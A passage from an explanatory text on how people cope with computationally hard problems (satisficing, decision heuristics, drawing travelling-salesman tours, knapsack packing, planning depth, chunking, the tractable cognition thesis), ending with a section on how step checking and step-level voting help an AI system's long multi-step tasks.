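Brunner and colleagues have listed replacements in case SH fails. The first would be that the exponent must be at least some fixed power of L, perhaps a small one such as L⁰·¹. If that failed too, theorists could ask whether the exponent must grow faster than every fixed power of log L. If the exponent were only proportional to log L, the number of steps would be polynomial, and P would equal NP.

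## How people cope with large sets and hard problems

Dynamic programming finds the shortest round trip through 20 cities by storing about 21 million partial routes, far more than anyone can remember. Yet people usually plan delivery rounds, pack suitcases and choose flats without much trouble, by ignoring most of the options or most of what they could find out about each one. Psychologists have counted the steps this saves and measured how much worse the resulting choices are.

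### Settling for good enough

Economists in the 1950s usually assumed that people work out which of their options is best and take it. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon objected that there was no evidence that people do these calculations, or even can, when a choice is at all complex. He wanted a theory that treats a person's limited computing capacity as part of the situation, like the top speed that limits where a runner can get to. This approach became known as bounded rationality.

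Simon gives the example of a person selling a house who considers $15,000 an acceptable price. If offers come one at a time, the seller can take the first one of at least $15,000, without ranking the offers or guessing what later buyers might pay. Simon named this strategy satisficing in 1956.

If one offer in ten is acceptable, a seller who takes the first acceptable one considers ten on average, whether there are 100 possible buyers or 100,000. Finding the highest of n offers takes at least n−1 comparisons, but a seller who doesn't need the highest can stop sooner. The number of offers considered grows as the threshold rises. A seller who holds out for an offer that only one buyer in 100,000 would make may have to consider nearly all of them. Simon suggested that people raise their threshold when acceptable options are easy to find and lower it when they are not.

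Simon also tried the idea on two chess positions. Eight moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ lines of play. Even with perfect move ordering, alpha–beta pruning would leave about 2 × 10¹² of them. Simon looked for a move that seemed to lead to a clearly won position, then examined the replies that might prevent it. This took fewer than 100 lines. Unlike alpha–beta pruning, this method can miss the best move.

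### Five ways to choose a job candidate

Many choices involve several qualities. The table shows four job candidates from an example in Bettman, Johnson and Payne (1988), *A Componential Analysis of Cognitive Effort in Choice*. A higher weight means a quality matters more. The names and minimum marks are invented.

| | Leadership | Creativity | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 6 | 4 | 2 |
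| Minimum mark | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Ana | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Ben | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Cleo | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Dev | 5 | 7 | 2 |

An employer who weighs everything multiplies each of a candidate's marks by its weight and adds up the results. Cleo scores 36 + 24 + 6 = 66, Dev 62, Ana 60 and Ben 44, so Cleo gets the job. Bettman and colleagues count 24 numbers read, 12 multiplications, 8 additions and 3 comparisons, or 47 steps in all.

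A satisficing employer considers one candidate at a time and rejects anyone who falls below a minimum. Ana and Ben fail on leadership and Cleo on creativity, but Dev meets all three minimums. This takes seven checks of three steps each: reading the minimum, reading the mark and comparing them. If Dev had come first, three checks would have been enough.

In elimination by aspects, which Tversky proposed in 1972, a person goes through the qualities one by one instead of the candidates. The employer starts with leadership, the most important quality, and eliminates Ana and Ben. The employer then considers creativity and eliminates Cleo, which leaves Dev. In Tversky's theory, people pick the next quality partly at random, favouring important ones, but later researchers often simplify the theory by taking the qualities in order of importance.

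Take-the-best is a rule for judging which of two things ranks higher, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein proposed it in 1996. A person goes through the clues from most to least reliable and stops at the first that differs between the two. If one city is the national capital, the person picks it and ignores the other clues. In Gigerenzer and Goldstein's simulations with German cities, the rule was about as accurate as multiple regression, a statistical method that weighs all the clues. The lexicographic rule, the version for more than two options, picks the option that is best on the most important quality and uses the next quality only to break a tie. Here it picks Cleo, who has the highest mark for leadership.

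Employers can also combine strategies by making a short list and weighing everything only for the people on it. Eliminating candidates on leadership leaves Cleo and Dev, and weighing their marks favours Cleo.

The next table counts each number read, each calculation and each comparison as one step, but does not count crossing off names. The last column assumes that half the remaining candidates fail each minimum. Only one candidate in 1,024 would meet all ten minimums at that rate, so the satisficing row assumes lower minimums, each met by 80 per cent of candidates. About one candidate in nine then meets all ten.

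| Strategy | Choice | Steps for 4 candidates, 3 qualities | Steps for n candidates, m qualities | Steps for 1,000 candidates, 10 qualities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing everything | Cleo | 47 | 4nm − 1 | about 40,000 |
| Short list, then weighing | Cleo | 37 | about 4n + m², plus the weighing | about 4,200 |
| Elimination by aspects | Dev | 22 | about 4n + m² | about 4,100 |
| Take-the-best (lexicographic) | Cleo | 12 | 2n + 2m − 2 | about 2,000 |
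| Satisficing | Dev | 21 | the same for any large n | about 125 |

Satisficing is the only one of these shortcuts in which the number of steps doesn't grow linearly with the number of candidates. The others still look at every candidate at least once, but they check few qualities for most of them, so the number of steps is no longer proportional to the number of candidates times the number of qualities. With satisficing, however, each extra quality makes acceptable candidates rarer if the minimums stay equally strict, so the expected length of the search grows exponentially with the number of qualities.

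### What the shortcuts cost in accuracy

To find out how good the resulting choices are, Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, simulated ten strategies on thousands of randomly generated choices. Each choice had two, five or eight options and two, five or eight attributes. A strategy scored 1 if it did as well as weighing everything and 0 if it did no better than picking at random. In some runs the simulation stopped each strategy after 50 operations and took either the best option found so far or a random pick from those not yet eliminated.

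The table gives results for six of the strategies, first when all attributes had similar weights and then when a few mattered much more than the rest. The operation counts are averages when no limit was set, and they include moves from one piece of information to the next.

| Strategy | Operations | Score, similar weights | Score, unequal weights | Similar weights, 50 operations | Unequal weights, 50 operations |
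|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing everything | 160 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Adding marks, ignoring weights | 85 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Short list, then weighing | about 105 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Lexicographic rule | 60 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Elimination by aspects | about 88 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Satisficing | 49 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

When the number of steps was tightly limited, weighing everything did worse than most of the shortcuts. It evaluates one option completely before starting the next, so the steps may run out before it reaches the best one. Elimination by aspects and the lexicographic rule compare all the options early on, though on only one attribute.

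No shortcut was best in every case. The lexicographic rule did well when one attribute mattered far more than the others, and ignoring the weights did well when they were similar. Payne and colleagues also removed every option that another option beat on every attribute, which left only choices with trade-offs. Satisficing then scored below 0.1, while the lexicographic rule still scored 0.67 and 0.90. The simulation put satisficing at a disadvantage, because stopping early saves little when there are at most eight options.

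### Do people change strategy when there are more options?

In 1976 John Payne studied how people choose among apartments and found that they tend to weigh all the information when there are only two, but begin to eliminate some after looking at only part of it when there are more. *Contingent Decision Behavior* (Payne, 1982) reports that 17 of the 18 participants changed in this way. In a later experiment with gambles, 14 of 25 did. *The Effects of Task Size and Similarity on the Decision Behavior of Bank Loan Officers* found that experienced loan officers also adapted their strategies to the task, although there had been reason to expect that experts would not.

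Adding more information about each apartment did not have this effect. That is surprising if people choose strategies only to save steps, because weighing everything takes about 4nm steps, so doubling the qualities adds as much work as doubling the options. In a study by Olshavsky, people given extra qualities kept the same rule but became more selective about which qualities they looked at. This may explain the result, since people can reduce the work by leaving out the least important qualities and still weighing the rest.

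Bettman and colleagues tested whether the number of steps predicts how long a choice takes. They trained seven adults to follow six strategies exactly, on problems with two to six candidates and two to four qualities. A computer hid the numbers in boxes and opened one only when the participant pointed at the box the strategy required. Weighing everything took about 18 seconds for the smallest problems and 155 for the largest, while the lexicographic rule went from about 9 seconds to 47. Reading a number, including moving the mouse, took an estimated 1.2 seconds, an addition 0.8 and a multiplication 2.2. A model with a separate time for each kind of step explained 84 per cent of the variation in response times, against 75 per cent for a model that only counted the numbers read.

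Payne and colleagues then gave people choices among four gambles, sometimes with a 15-second deadline. In pilot studies without a deadline, people had taken about 50 seconds. With the deadline, they opened an average of 15 to 18 boxes, down from 28 to 47. When one outcome was much more likely than the others, people tended to compare the gambles on one outcome at a time, as the simulation suggested they should.

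At first the deadline lowered people's scores. On the same scale as in the simulation, they scored 0.33 with it and 0.63 without it in the first half of the experiment, but 0.63 with it and 0.61 without it in the second half. A second experiment with a 25-second deadline showed a similar improvement. People apparently needed practice to find a strategy that suited the deadline, but then lost little or nothing by having less time.

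### Drawing short tours

People also do surprisingly well at the travelling salesman problem when it is presented as a map. In 1996 James MacGregor and Thomas Ormerod asked people to draw the shortest tour through 10 or 20 points, and most of the tours were close to the best known. They proposed that people start from the outer boundary, the shape of a rubber band stretched around all the points. On a flat map, the shortest tour always visits the points on this boundary in order, so someone who sees the boundary can rule out most of the possible tours. The maps in the study were unusually regular, though, and the evidence for this explanation is weaker on random maps.

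In *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems with Varying Numbers of Nodes* (2006), Dry, Lee and colleagues tested much larger maps. Forty people each drew one tour at each of twelve sizes, from 10 to 120 cities, with no time limit. Five others traced tours already on the screen, to estimate how long the mouse movements alone took.

The time people took to make a tour rose by about 1.7 seconds per city, from about 23 seconds for 10 cities to 212 for 120, according to the fitted line. Excluding mouse movements, it rose by about 1.1 seconds per city. An n log n curve fitted the times about as well as a straight line, but a quadratic curve fitted far worse. There are about 3 × 10¹⁹⁶ possible tours of 120 cities, so people must have considered almost none of them.

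The tours became less accurate as the maps grew to 70 cities. On larger maps, they stayed about 11 per cent longer than the shortest tours a computer had found. The computer used a heuristic, so the true gap may be slightly larger.

The participants were not finding the shortest tour, so these results do not mean that people solve an NP-hard problem in linear time. The results also measure seconds rather than steps. Dry and colleagues argue that the nearly linear growth in time rules out several standard computer heuristics as models of what people do, since those take n² steps or more. But this assumes that people perform the steps one at a time. If the visual system groups nearby cities across the whole map at once, the number of steps could grow faster than the time.

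People perform less consistently when they can't rely on the layout of the map. In *Disentangling perceptual and analytical processes*, Baradaran, VanDrunen and colleagues (2026) gave each of 50 cities one of two colours and added a penalty for travelling between cities of different colours. Two cities that look close together may carry this penalty, so people have to calculate what they could otherwise judge by eye. Participants' tours were between 3 and 32 per cent worse than the best tour. Some people visited all the cities of one colour before the other, which takes only two switches, while one person made 22 switches on average.

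### Packing a knapsack

People get less visual help with the knapsack problem. In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) gave 20 people eight problems, with two attempts at each and up to four minutes per attempt. Each problem had 10 to 12 items, according to *Uncertainty and computational complexity*. A computer added up the weights and values, so participants only had to decide what to pack.

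Participants found the best set in 37 per cent of attempts. On average they tried only 14 different sets, out of about 1,400 that filled the knapsack. Trying that many at random would have found the best set about 10 per cent of the time.

The average answer was worth 97.4 per cent of the best one, while a randomly chosen full knapsack was worth 85.3 per cent. On a scale like the one Payne and colleagues used, where random choice scores 0 and the best answer scores 1, people scored about 0.82. They came closest to the best value on the problems that the fewest people solved, so a set worth almost as much as the best one may still contain quite different items.

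Murawski and Bossaerts measured each problem's difficulty by its Sahni-k, the smallest number of items someone has to choose in advance so that packing the rest by highest value per kilogram gives the best set. In the earlier suitcase example, this heuristic alone missed the best set, the camera and the tent. If someone packs the tent first, the heuristic then adds the camera, so Sahni-k is 1. With n items, there are n ways to choose one in advance, n(n−1)/2 ways to choose two, and so on.

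People succeeded less often when Sahni-k was higher and when there were more items. They tended to choose their first few items for their high value per kilogram, then tried to improve the selection by swapping. Those who swapped several items at once did better on problems with a high Sahni-k. The size of the table that dynamic programming would need did not predict success, which makes sense because nobody could memorise such a table.

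Instances of the same size can also differ in difficulty. *The neural dynamics associated with computational complexity* describes a yes-or-no version of the task, in which people decide whether any set of items that fits is worth at least a target amount. The hard cases have intermediate targets, because a very low target is easy to reach and a very high one is obviously out of reach. Random logical formulas follow a similar pattern. Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022), in *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, calculated how much computation individual instances require, using measures that do not depend on the type of task. These measures predicted people's speed and accuracy in three different tasks.

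### Planning ahead

With two possible actions at each step, there are 256 possible eight-step plans. One way to save effort is to stop following a path as soon as it looks bad. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) found that people do this when they come to a large loss. Suppose one path loses 100 points and then gains 140, while every other path gains 10. Someone who stops at the loss never discovers that the first path is the best. Participants kept stopping at large losses even when it left them much worse off, and a general dislike of losses did not fully explain it.

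Another way to reduce computation is to plan less far ahead. *Prospective Optimization with Limited Resources* studied people choosing a path through a display that branched in two at every step. Looking d steps ahead means adding up the values along 2ᵈ paths. Going from four steps to five takes about two and a half times as many additions, but a person can offset this by making new plans less often. Participants who looked further ahead did so, as if they all had a similar limit on computation.

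People also look further ahead when a problem requires it. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, participants worked on puzzles on their phones in which they had to collect gems without crossing the same point twice. Always going to the nearest gem solved some puzzles, while others required a plan that covered up to eight gems. Participants tended to plan about as far ahead as each puzzle required.

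Practice increases planning depth. Van Opheusden and colleagues showed this in 2023 with a version of noughts and crosses in which players try to get four in a row on a 36-square board. They fitted a computer model to people's moves and found that stronger players looked further ahead. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* uses a version of this model for experienced players, with settings that correspond to looking about five moves ahead. An empty board allows about 45 million sequences of five moves. The model expands only 636 positions, choosing the most promising ones, and so considers fewer than 23,000 moves.

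### Chunking

Experts can also reduce the number of items they have to think about by grouping them into what psychologists call chunks. Most people find it hard to remember the twelve digits 1, 9, 4, 5, 1, 7, 8, 9, 2, 0, 0, 1, but easy to remember them as three chunks, the years 1945, 1789 and 2001.

In chess, a chunk is a familiar arrangement of pieces, typically three or four, according to *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players*. Players store these arrangements in long-term memory along with the moves that tend to accompany them. A position with 24 pieces might consist of six chunks of four, which reduces the pairs to consider from 276 to 15 and the subsets from nearly 17 million to 64. The order of growth stays the same, but reducing the number of items makes the most difference when growth is steep.

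Like an index, a collection of chunks takes a long time to build and helps only with material it fits. In a 1973 experiment, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position for five seconds and asked them to reconstruct it. A master did far better than weaker players on positions from real games, but had almost no advantage when the pieces were placed randomly. Chunks can also hide good ideas. Someone who treats four pieces as a unit considers only 64 subsets because they ignore any that would split a unit, and the best plan may involve just one of those four pieces.

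### When is a shortcut the best use of limited steps?

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed resource-rational analysis to explain why people use particular shortcuts. The idea is that people use the procedure that gives the best result after subtracting the cost of thinking. For each procedure that a mind can carry out, the quantity to maximise is

expected value of the answer − cost per step × number of steps.

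In the simulation by Payne and colleagues, when the weights were unequal, weighing everything scored 1.00 in 160 operations and the lexicographic rule scored 0.90 in 60. The extra 100 operations are worthwhile only if they cost less than a tenth of what is at stake, meaning the difference in value between the best option and a random one. If each operation takes a second and the person values their time at $18 an hour, 100 operations cost 50 cents. The lexicographic rule is then the better choice when less than $5 is at stake, and weighing everything is better when more is.

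The theory also predicts that people will think longer when thinking helps more. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* found that chess players spent more time on positions where calculating ahead was more likely to improve their move.

Critics object that researchers can make the theory fit almost any behaviour. A researcher who finds that people don't follow the best procedure can change how much time or effort a step is assumed to take, the list of procedures the mind can carry out, or what people are assumed to want. Lieder and Griffiths include such revisions in their method as a way to learn about the mind's limits. But with enough freedom to revise, no result would count against the theory.

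In the knapsack experiment, participants' answers soon stopped improving on average, yet they kept searching for most of the time they spent on each attempt. Murawski and Bossaerts point out that this contradicts the principle of stopping when the likely gain no longer justifies further effort. The behaviour may still fit the theory, since participants may have had no quick way to tell whether a better set existed, or may have enjoyed the puzzle, but the theory did not predict it.

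Researchers can limit this freedom by measuring the costs separately. Bettman and colleagues' model explained 84 per cent of the variation in response times with their own estimates of the time per step, and 81 per cent with figures from earlier studies of other mental tasks. This supports the way they count costs, but their participants had to follow prescribed strategies, so it doesn't show that people choose the best one. The experiments with deadlines test that better, because the researchers used a simulation to identify the best strategies before looking at what people did. People's strategies changed in the predicted direction, but their poor scores in the first half suggest that they had to learn which shortcut to use.

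## Tractability as a test for theories of the mind

Many theories in psychology include a claim about what the mind works out, such as the most valuable set of items or the most probable cause of a noise. If working that out takes far more steps than a mind could perform, the theory is implausible, even if it fits people's answers to small problems. Van Rooij called this the tractable cognition thesis in *Tractable Cognition* (2003) and made the name standard with a 2008 article. The thesis concerns what the mind computes, so psychologists can apply it without knowing the method the mind uses.

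### Two versions of the thesis

The thesis needs a definition of "tractable". Marcello Frixione and others took it to mean solvable in polynomial time, which van Rooij calls the P-cognition thesis. Van Rooij proposed a more permissive version, the FPT-cognition thesis, where FPT stands for fixed-parameter tractable. It also allows exponential growth if that growth depends only on a parameter that is small in practice, as in the detective's method for discarding contradictory witness statements.

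Suppose a theory holds that people who notice contradictions among their beliefs give up as few beliefs as possible to remove them. This is the detective's problem again, which is NP-hard, so the P version rules the theory out. But a method that takes about 2ᵏn steps can find which k of n beliefs to give up. At 10,000 steps a second, a person with 1,000 beliefs would need less than two minutes if they had to give up ten, and 29 hours if they had to give up twenty. The FPT version therefore allows the theory for people whose beliefs are nearly consistent.

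A small parameter doesn't always make a problem tractable. Suppose someone wants to find ten people who, between them, know everyone else in a village of 1,000. Computer scientists call this the dominating set problem, and no known method confines the exponential growth in running time to the size of the group. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten, and trying them all at 10,000 a second would take 830 billion years.

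Some psychologists think a task is too complicated for the mind if the number of steps it takes grows faster than n², so they might see the FPT version as far too generous. Van Rooij replies that a method with an exponential part can be faster. If k is 10, a method that takes 2ᵏ + n steps beats one that takes n² steps whenever there are more than 32 items. The FPT version's weakness is that it doesn't define "small" exactly. Psychologists have to find out how large the parameter gets in real life.

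### Checking beliefs for consistency

The philosopher Christopher Cherniak made an early argument of this kind in *Minimal Rationality* (1986). If rational people must have consistent beliefs, they need some way to check them, such as a truth table, which has a line for every combination of true and false. Cherniak pointed out that a computer that checked each line in the time light takes to cross a proton could run for 20 billion years, then a common estimate of the age of the universe, without finishing the table for 138 independent beliefs.

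The figure holds up. A truth table for 138 beliefs has about 3.5 × 10⁴¹ lines. If the computer checked each line in the time light takes to cross a proton, about 5.6 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds, it would need 62 billion years to finish. In 13.8 billion years, the current estimate of the universe's age, it could finish the table for 135 beliefs. A machine that checked 1,000 lines a second would be more than 10²⁰ times slower, but it could still finish the table for 68 beliefs in that time.

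This rules out truth tables, but people could check their beliefs by other methods, as SAT solvers do with formulas. The broader argument is that checking consistency is NP-hard, so no method is fast for every set of beliefs unless P = NP. The refutation of ETH doesn't change this argument, since the new algorithms still take more than polynomial time.

Van Rooij reports that Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater took this result as a reason to abandon logic-based theories of everyday reasoning, while Hector Levesque wanted to keep logic but restrict it. Van Rooij sides with Levesque, because one hard problem doesn't discredit a whole approach. Suppose, for example, that beliefs are restricted to plain facts, rules such as "if A and B, then C", and denials such as "A and B are not both true". A person can then start from the facts, draw each conclusion once and see whether the result breaks a denial.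 The number of steps grows only linearly with the total length of the beliefs.

### Matching a picture to a target

In 1990 John Tsotsos used complexity theory to argue that vision depends on knowing what to look for. Someone searching a noisy picture has to decide whether part of it matches a target closely enough. In van Rooij's simplified version of Tsotsos's model, the visual system takes the brightness of the picture and of the target at each pixel and calculates their difference and their product. A match needs a low total difference and a high total product.

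| Pixel | Picture | Target | Difference | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose a match requires a total difference of at most 1 and a total product of at least 26. If the target determines which pixels to compare, in this case all four, a single pass finds a total difference of 3, which is too large for a match. The number of steps grows linearly with the number of pixels. If the target doesn't determine which pixels to compare, any subset of them might be the object. Pixels 1, 3 and 4 match, with a difference of 1 and a product of 27, but finding them could mean trying all 16 subsets. Tsotsos proved that this unguided version is NP-complete (both NP-hard and in NP) and concluded that its running time must be exponential in the number of pixels.

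Paul Kube objected that the conclusion doesn't follow. The unguided task resembles packing a suitcase, with each pixel's difference as an item's weight and its product as the item's value, so dynamic programming can solve it. The table needs one entry for each combination of a pixel and a possible total difference. If brightness runs from 0 to 255, the total difference for 1,000 pixels can't exceed 255,000, so 255 million entries are enough, whereas the pixels have about 10³⁰¹ subsets. As with the suitcase, the running time is exponential only in the number of digits, in this case the digits of the brightness values.

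Tsotsos replied that the exponential claim had been "a good way of making the point for a noncomputational audience", but admitted that it left a lot out. Van Rooij agrees with Kube and points out that his method is fixed-parameter tractable, with the maximum brightness as the parameter. Unguided matching therefore fails the P version of the test but passes the FPT version.

Kube's method could still be too slow for vision. It would need up to 255 trillion entries for a million pixels, while people can spot a uniquely coloured letter in about half a second. But the hardness also depends on Tsotsos's assumption that an object can be any scattered set of pixels. If an object had to fill a rectangle, a picture of 32 by 32 pixels would contain only 278,784 candidates. The NP-completeness proof is weak evidence that the visual system needs guidance, though Tsotsos may still be right that it does,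 and people do search faster when they know the target's colour.

### Behaving "as if"

Chater and Oaksford, who explain much of human reasoning as probability calculation, also defend theories that fail the test. They argue that people can behave as if they had calculated the best response without doing the calculation, just as a bird can fly without knowing any aerodynamics. On this view, it doesn't matter if the calculation is intractable.

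van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations*, considered five things that "as if" could mean. It could mean that the brain gets the answer by a physical process other than computation. Some researchers have claimed, for example, that soap films find the shortest network connecting a set of points, which is an NP-hard problem. Such claims have not stood up to scrutiny. It could also mean that the calculation is unconscious and looks nothing like a mathematician's. This doesn't help, because NP-hardness applies to every algorithm, including one that runs on a network of neurons.

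Evolution or learning could not have stored all the answers in the brain in advance, because there are too many. With only 100 familiar items, a person could face any of about 10³⁰ different sets of options, and people also cope with items they have never seen. Evolution may instead have selected which function the brain computes, but the brain would still have to compute it.

The remaining possibilities are that people use a heuristic or an approximation. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham had already argued in 2012 that an intractable theory can't be defended by saying that people use a heuristic. The traveller with the 5-kilogram suitcase will pack the camera and the tent if they find the most valuable set, but the camera and the coat if they pack by value per kilogram. An experiment can't confirm both predictions, so a psychologist who believes in the heuristic should describe the mind as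 computing what the heuristic produces.

Unless P = NP, a fast heuristic for an NP-hard problem must fail on infinitely many inputs, so the two predictions must differ in infinitely many cases. If the heuristic failed on only finitely many inputs, adding a list of the right answers for those would give a fast method that always worked.

Intractable theories can still be useful under this argument. The shortest tour, for example, is a good standard for judging the tours people drew on maps. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that an intractable function can serve as a working hypothesis until someone finds the right one. But a theory of the best answer doesn't explain why a person's heuristic comes close to it.

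Unlike a heuristic, an approximation guarantees a limit on the error. Van Rooij and colleagues want the theory to include that limit, so that psychologists can test whether the approximate task is tractable. Packing a knapsack to within 1 per cent of the best value would pass this test, but many theories based on probability would fail. In one common model, the mind looks for the most probable explanation of what it observes, yet even finding an explanation with a probability above zero is NP-hard in general. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that anyone who appeals to approximation has to show that it is possible for the specific task.

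They also write that every algorithm for an NP-hard function takes exponential time. Nobody had proved this, and the refutation of ETH shows that it is false for 3-SAT. van Rooij (2015), in *How the curse of intractability can be cognitive science's blessing*, requires only that such algorithms take more than polynomial time, which is still correct if P ≠ NP.

### Real inputs are finite

Orders of growth describe what happens as n increases without limit, but people reason only about limited inputs. In *Descriptive complexity, computational tractability, and the logical and cognitive foundations of mathematics*, Pantsar argues that polynomial time is a rough guide for theories of the mind and should not be a strict limit. The polynomial-time criterion does not reflect the input sizes people deal with or the methods they use, such as drawing a diagram.

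The numbers support this objection. At 1,000 steps a second, 2ⁿ steps take about a second for 10 items, 12 days for 30 and 35,000 years for 50. A theory that requires exponentially many steps is therefore acceptable if people never handle more than about 10 items. A theory that requires polynomially many steps can require even more, since n¹⁰ is larger than 2ⁿ for every n from 2 to 58.

Van Rooij accepts that intractability doesn't matter for small inputs, and the FPT version allows for this because n can be the small parameter. The final test is whether the number of steps for the largest inputs people handle fits their step budget. The order of growth is still a useful warning, because experiments often use a handful of items and theorists then apply the results to everyday life, where there may be hundreds. Parallel processing wouldn't help much. Even if each of the brain's 86 billion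 neurons could try combinations separately, a theory that needs 2ⁿ steps could cover only 36 more items.

Worst-case results raise a similar difficulty, since the hard inputs may never occur. Van Rooij answers that a theory should then state which inputs it covers. An explanation of how birds fly has to cover only the winds they normally meet, not every possible storm. Likewise, an intractable theory may be too general rather than wrong, and restricting its inputs may make it tractable.

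A theorist could abuse this freedom by adding restrictions until any theory passed, but a restriction also implies a prediction. If a task is manageable only because some parameter is small, people should do worse as that parameter grows. The knapsack experiments showed a pattern of this kind. People succeeded less often on problems where they would have had to choose more items in advance for the value-per-kilogram rule to work.

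### Categories, sentences and other minds

In *Tractability and the computational mind*, Szymanik and Verbrugge (2019) review evidence from categorisation, language and social reasoning, and describe several cases in which the P version fails but the FPT version holds.

Categorisation shows how this can happen. In 2000 Jacob Feldman reported that people learn a category more easily when a short logical formula describes it. "Red" is easier than "red or large but not both". Finding the shortest formula is intractable in general unless P = NP, so the P version would reject a theory that says people search for the shortest formula. But Feldman's categories involved only three or four features. With three yes-or-no features, there are eight kinds of object and 256 possible categories.

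Checking whether a sentence is true can also be a hard problem. In its strictest sense, "most of the villagers know one another" means that more than half of them form a group in which everybody knows everybody else. Checking this is NP-hard, like finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. People could still check it for a hamlet of six, or understand the sentence in a weaker sense that is easier to check.

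In one case of social reasoning, Szymanik and Verbrugge found that the tasks people seem to find harder were not the ones with higher computational complexity. This counts against using complexity classes to predict how hard people will find a task. It doesn't refute the tractable cognition thesis, which only rules out tasks that would take too many steps and doesn't rank the rest by difficulty.

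### Finding the right heuristics

Gigerenzer and his colleagues present heuristics as a tractable alternative to theories based on logic or probability. In their adaptive toolbox theory, the mind has a collection of heuristics that suit its environment. Each heuristic takes little computation to use, but evolution or learning has to find a collection that works. Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues (2018), in *Demons of Ecological Rationality*, argue that this moves the intractable work from using the heuristics to finding them.

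Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019), in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, set out the proof and extend it. An environment consists of situations, in each of which some events occur and some actions are satisfactory. A heuristic checks a few events in order and takes the action attached to the first one that fits, or a default action if none does. A toolbox contains several heuristics and a rule for choosing between them. The task is to find a toolbox of limited size that picks a satisfactory action in at least a given share of situations. This task is NP-hard, and the proof reduces the dominating set problem to it.

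Suppose a newcomer to the village of 1,000 people must call a doctor whenever somebody is ill. Villagers look worried exactly when they or someone they know is ill. The newcomer has time to check only ten faces, and uses the heuristic "call the doctor if any of these ten looks worried." This works every time only if each of the other villagers knows at least one of the ten. Otherwise, some illness would leave all ten faces calm, just as if everyone were well. Choosing the ten faces is therefore the dominating set problem.

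Rich and colleagues show that the task is still NP-hard even if a good toolbox is certain to exist. It is also NP-hard if the environment changes by only one event, situation or action at a time and the old toolbox worked well before the change. A small change can require a completely different toolbox, so evolution or learning that makes only small improvements could get stuck.

The problem is hard even when the toolbox has only one heuristic, and even when there are only two possible actions and exactly one is right in each situation. With two such actions, though, the problem can be hard only if the required success rate is above one-half, because always taking the action that is right more often succeeds at least half the time.

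These results show that, unless P = NP, no fast process can find a good toolbox in every possible environment. People may still have good heuristics. Real environments may be easier, and Sweers found in the 2015 thesis *Adapting the Adaptive Toolbox* that adaptation can be efficient under certain restrictions on the environment. Rich and colleagues compare the suggestion that evolution was simply lucky to attributing 100 tails in a row to a lucky coin. Luck could produce that sequence, but a good explanation would show why it was likely.

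Heuristics that check very few cues are also much easier to find. If the newcomer needed only two faces, there would be 499,500 pairs to try instead of 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten. Choosing among a few familiar heuristics is easier still, because a person can try each in turn. In the experiments with gambles, participants learned to cope with a 15-second deadline within a single experiment. This shows that people can adapt their strategies to a new task, but not where the strategies came from.

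*How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (2020) extends the argument to two other attempts to make theories of the mind tractable, resource-rational analysis and massive modularity (the theory that the mind consists of many specialised systems). Both rely on evolution to supply efficient procedures but do not explain how evolution could find them in a feasible number of steps.

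## What extra computation buys an AI system's search

People can't do much to speed up their own thinking, so they cope with hard problems through heuristics and practice. AI developers can also give a system more steps, by training a model for longer, letting it reason for longer or running many copies at once. How much the extra steps help depends largely on whether the system can tell a promising partial answer from a bad one.

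### Compounding errors

Suppose an AI system has to get 50 steps right in a row and has a 90 per cent chance of getting each one right, regardless of the earlier steps. The probability of getting all 50 right is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. If the system can check only the finished answer, it needs about 194 attempts on average, or about 9,700 steps. If it can check each step and redo the wrong ones, it needs an average of 1/0.9 tries per step, or about 56 tries in total, plus a check after each.

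If each step of a task succeeds with probability p, all L steps succeed with probability p^L. Retrying the whole task until it succeeds takes 1/p^L attempts on average, which grows exponentially with L. Checking each step and retrying only the steps that fail takes L/p steps on average, which grows linearly. With 100 steps and p = 0.9, the first method takes an average of about 37,600 attempts at the whole task, and the second takes about 111 steps.

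Getting more steps right the first time helps just as much. If accuracy on each step rises from 90 to 99 per cent, the 50-step task takes fewer than two attempts on average instead of 194, even with no checks along the way.

Many tasks have no reliable way to check whether a single step brings a solution closer. The rules of chess show whether a move is legal, but not whether it is good. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, can confirm that each line follows from the earlier ones, but not that it leads towards the theorem. In such tasks, a search has to rely on a heuristic judgement of which steps look promising.

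### Voting on each step

Without a checker, a system can generate each step several times and take a vote. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tried this on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

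Their system, MAKER, makes separate calls to a language model for each move and provides only the information needed for that move. It keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other, and it throws out badly formatted answers, which are more likely to be wrong. If each vote is right with probability p and all the wrong votes agree, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability

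1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

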